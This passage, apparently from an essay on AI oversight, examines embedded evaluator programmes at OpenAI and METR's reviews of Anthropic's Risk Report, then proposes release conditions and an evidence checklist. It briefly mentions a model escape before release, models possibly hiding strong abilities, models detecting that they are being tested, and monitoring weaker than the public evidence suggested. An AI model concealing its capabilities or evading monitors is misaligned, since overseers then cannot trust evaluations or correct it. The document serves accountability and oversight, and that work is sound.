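The rule about confidential information doesn't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, according to Apollo's statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). But OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a finding, and Apollo can then only tell readers that something important is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

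The agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed of these and has several useful features. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs and the use of equipment and a workspace. It will report which access requests OpenAI refused. An unredacted version of its findings goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides what they may see. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the Hugging Face attack and the September escape both happened before any release.

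OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to people on an approved list. Von Arx says employees "help you find your blind spots". The Nimrod's crews could have done the same. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

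Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it. That view seems about right for Apollo, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's role, as Mowshowitz also says, looks more like contract work. That work may make the models safer, but an outsider shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI.

### Whether embedded assessors are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. By contrast, bank supervisors, whom Anthropic's chief executive has cited as a precedent,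 have legal authority.

The point about power is correct. The point about independence is more doubtful, because METR has published findings that Anthropic must have disliked. But working beside the same people for a year may make assessors less critical, just as NASA's engineers got used to damaged seals. A company could reduce this risk by bringing in new assessors every year or so and having a second organisation, based elsewhere, check a sample of their work. It makes sense to keep resident assessors as well, because visiting auditors know too little.

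Even a fully independent assessor may be unable to change anything. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what assessors find. Without these, Bogen warns, outside evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

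### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outside assessor can contribute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It has the form of a safety case, with a chain of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

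Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

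It can be reasonable to accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. A hospital might agree that the drug-dose assistant has harmed nobody, because a pharmacist still recalculates every dose, and also find that the vendor's evidence about the model is poor. The hospital would then know that it has to keep the pharmacist. Similarly, anyone who accepts METR's reasoning has to check again whenever the models become more capable, and the July finding becomes less reliable as models get better at hiding what they can do. Anthropic lists stronger hidden abilities among the limitations of its report.

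Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions.

METR had much better access for two documents in November about the risk that AI dangerously speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had found that Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

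The better access came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern but also something a company would want for commercial reasons. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and describe what was missing. But it also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and nobody outside can check. The public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but doesn't fully meet the standard of trustworthiness that people can verify.

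### The case against calling safety an ongoing practice

If every safety finding is temporary and incomplete, a company can use this to excuse almost anything. It can release a system early on the grounds that no amount of testing would have been enough. Its customers then do the testing, usually without having agreed to it. When something goes wrong, the company can describe the harm as a lesson and point to the repair. It can also deny that it failed, because it never said what would count as failure.

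Suppose the retailer considers one harmful reply in 10,000 conversations acceptable, but its new agent gives eight in 10,000. The team can halve the rate every three months, so the agent will reach the target in nine months. The retailer releases it to everybody now and promises continuous improvement. At a million conversations a day, customers receive 72,000 harmful replies in the first three months, 36,000 in the next three and 18,000 in the last three, a total of 126,000. Every quarter, the retailer truthfully reports that harmful replies have fallen by half.

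Companies talk about safety in a way that makes this possible. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 public safety documents from three major AI chatbot developers. They used critical discourse analysis, a method for examining how language establishes power and makes some arrangements seem normal. The companies' documents spread responsibility widely among companies, users and governments, but left it unclear who had to answer for a failure. The companies described risk as broad and urgent, requiring constant monitoring, red-teaming and gradual release. De and colleagues argue that such language makes treating safety as an experiment seem normal, and presents the companies as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

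This is an interpretation of what three companies wrote, not evidence of what they did, and researchers with different politics might read the same documents differently. Engineers with no product to sell also recommend constant monitoring and gradual release, for reasons that don't depend on who benefits. But De and colleagues have identified a real problem, which is that careful and careless companies can use the same language. The argument for continuing work is that a finding made before release is not enough. That doesn't mean a company can do without one, although the slogan makes it easy to draw that conclusion.

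### Minimum conditions and dated records

The way to prevent this is to attach conditions to the release itself. Before the public uses a system, its operator should have:

- a written limit for each serious harm, and the name of the person who accepted it;
- evidence that the system meets those limits for the number of people in the first stage of release;
- a way to stop or restrict the system that staff have tried out and timed;
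- indicators for the main assumptions, with someone on duty to respond to them;
- a written statement of the results that would make it withdraw the system.

The retailer's agent fails the second condition. In 10,000 tests we would expect about eight harmful replies, and the limit is one. If the team can improve the agent only with real conversations, the retailer could recruit 1% of its customers for a trial, tell them what is wrong with the agent, and let them talk to a human instead. Nine months of the trial would produce about 1,260 harmful replies, compared with 126,000 with all customers, assuming that the team learns as quickly from the smaller group. The retailer shouldn't call this trial a release.

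The conditions are useful to outsiders only if nobody can rewrite them afterwards. The simplest safeguard is to give a dated copy to an assessor or a regulator before the release. A company that wants to keep the document secret can instead publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Anyone who sees the document later can recalculate the code, which will be different if even one word has changed. But a company could prepare three versions with different limits, publish a fingerprint of each, and later produce whichever one suits it. Outsiders should therefore insist on a single numbered series with no gaps.

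This answers the complaint that there is no point at which a company has failed. If the retailer wrote down a rate of one in 10,000 and the actual rate is two in 10,000, it has failed, however much it has improved. This also partly answers the complaint about early release, because the operator must have evidence for a specific claim before anyone is exposed.

It does much less for people who never agreed to be exposed, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car. Even a system that stays within its limit will hurt somebody eventually, and an honest record doesn't compensate them. A company can also choose a limit so loose that it never fails, and SB 53 and the European code both leave developers plenty of room to do that. An outsider can at least compare different companies' limits and ask why one is ten times higher. Deciding which limit is acceptable is a political question that inspecting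 records can't settle. The conditions also cover only the hazards that somebody thought of, so OpenAI could have met them all in April 2025 without mentioning sycophancy.

### Evidence to request

A buyer, journalist or regulator can ask for the following from any organisation that says it practises safety. A small operator may not have all of these, but should be able to explain what it does instead.

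| Ask for | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The safety claim for the version now in use | A specific harm, rate, group of users and setting, with a date and the name of whoever accepted the risk |
| The tests behind it | How many, how staff chose them, how many failures they found, and whether the model could tell that it was being tested |
| Six months of readings from the safety indicators | Thresholds that date from before the readings, and a recorded response each time a reading crossed one |
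| The log of changes | Every change to the model, instructions, tools and safeguards, with the tests that staff repeated |
| Records of reviews | Versions that reviewers blocked or delayed, and the share of planted faults they found |
| The last emergency stop, real or practised | The time from alert to halt, and who gave the order |
| Incidents and near misses | The dates of the first harm, its detection, and the notice to those affected; a blank record is a reason to ask how anyone looks |
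| One completed repair | Results from the same situation before and after, and a search for the same fault elsewhere |
| Certificates in full | The version, department or site they cover, the expiry date and the auditors' criticisms |
| The terms of any outside assessment | Who pays, who chooses the assessors, what access the company refused, and what it can redact |
| The conditions for withdrawal | A dated statement that an outsider held before the release |
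| An hour with someone who works with the system on the night shift | Whether their account matches the documents |
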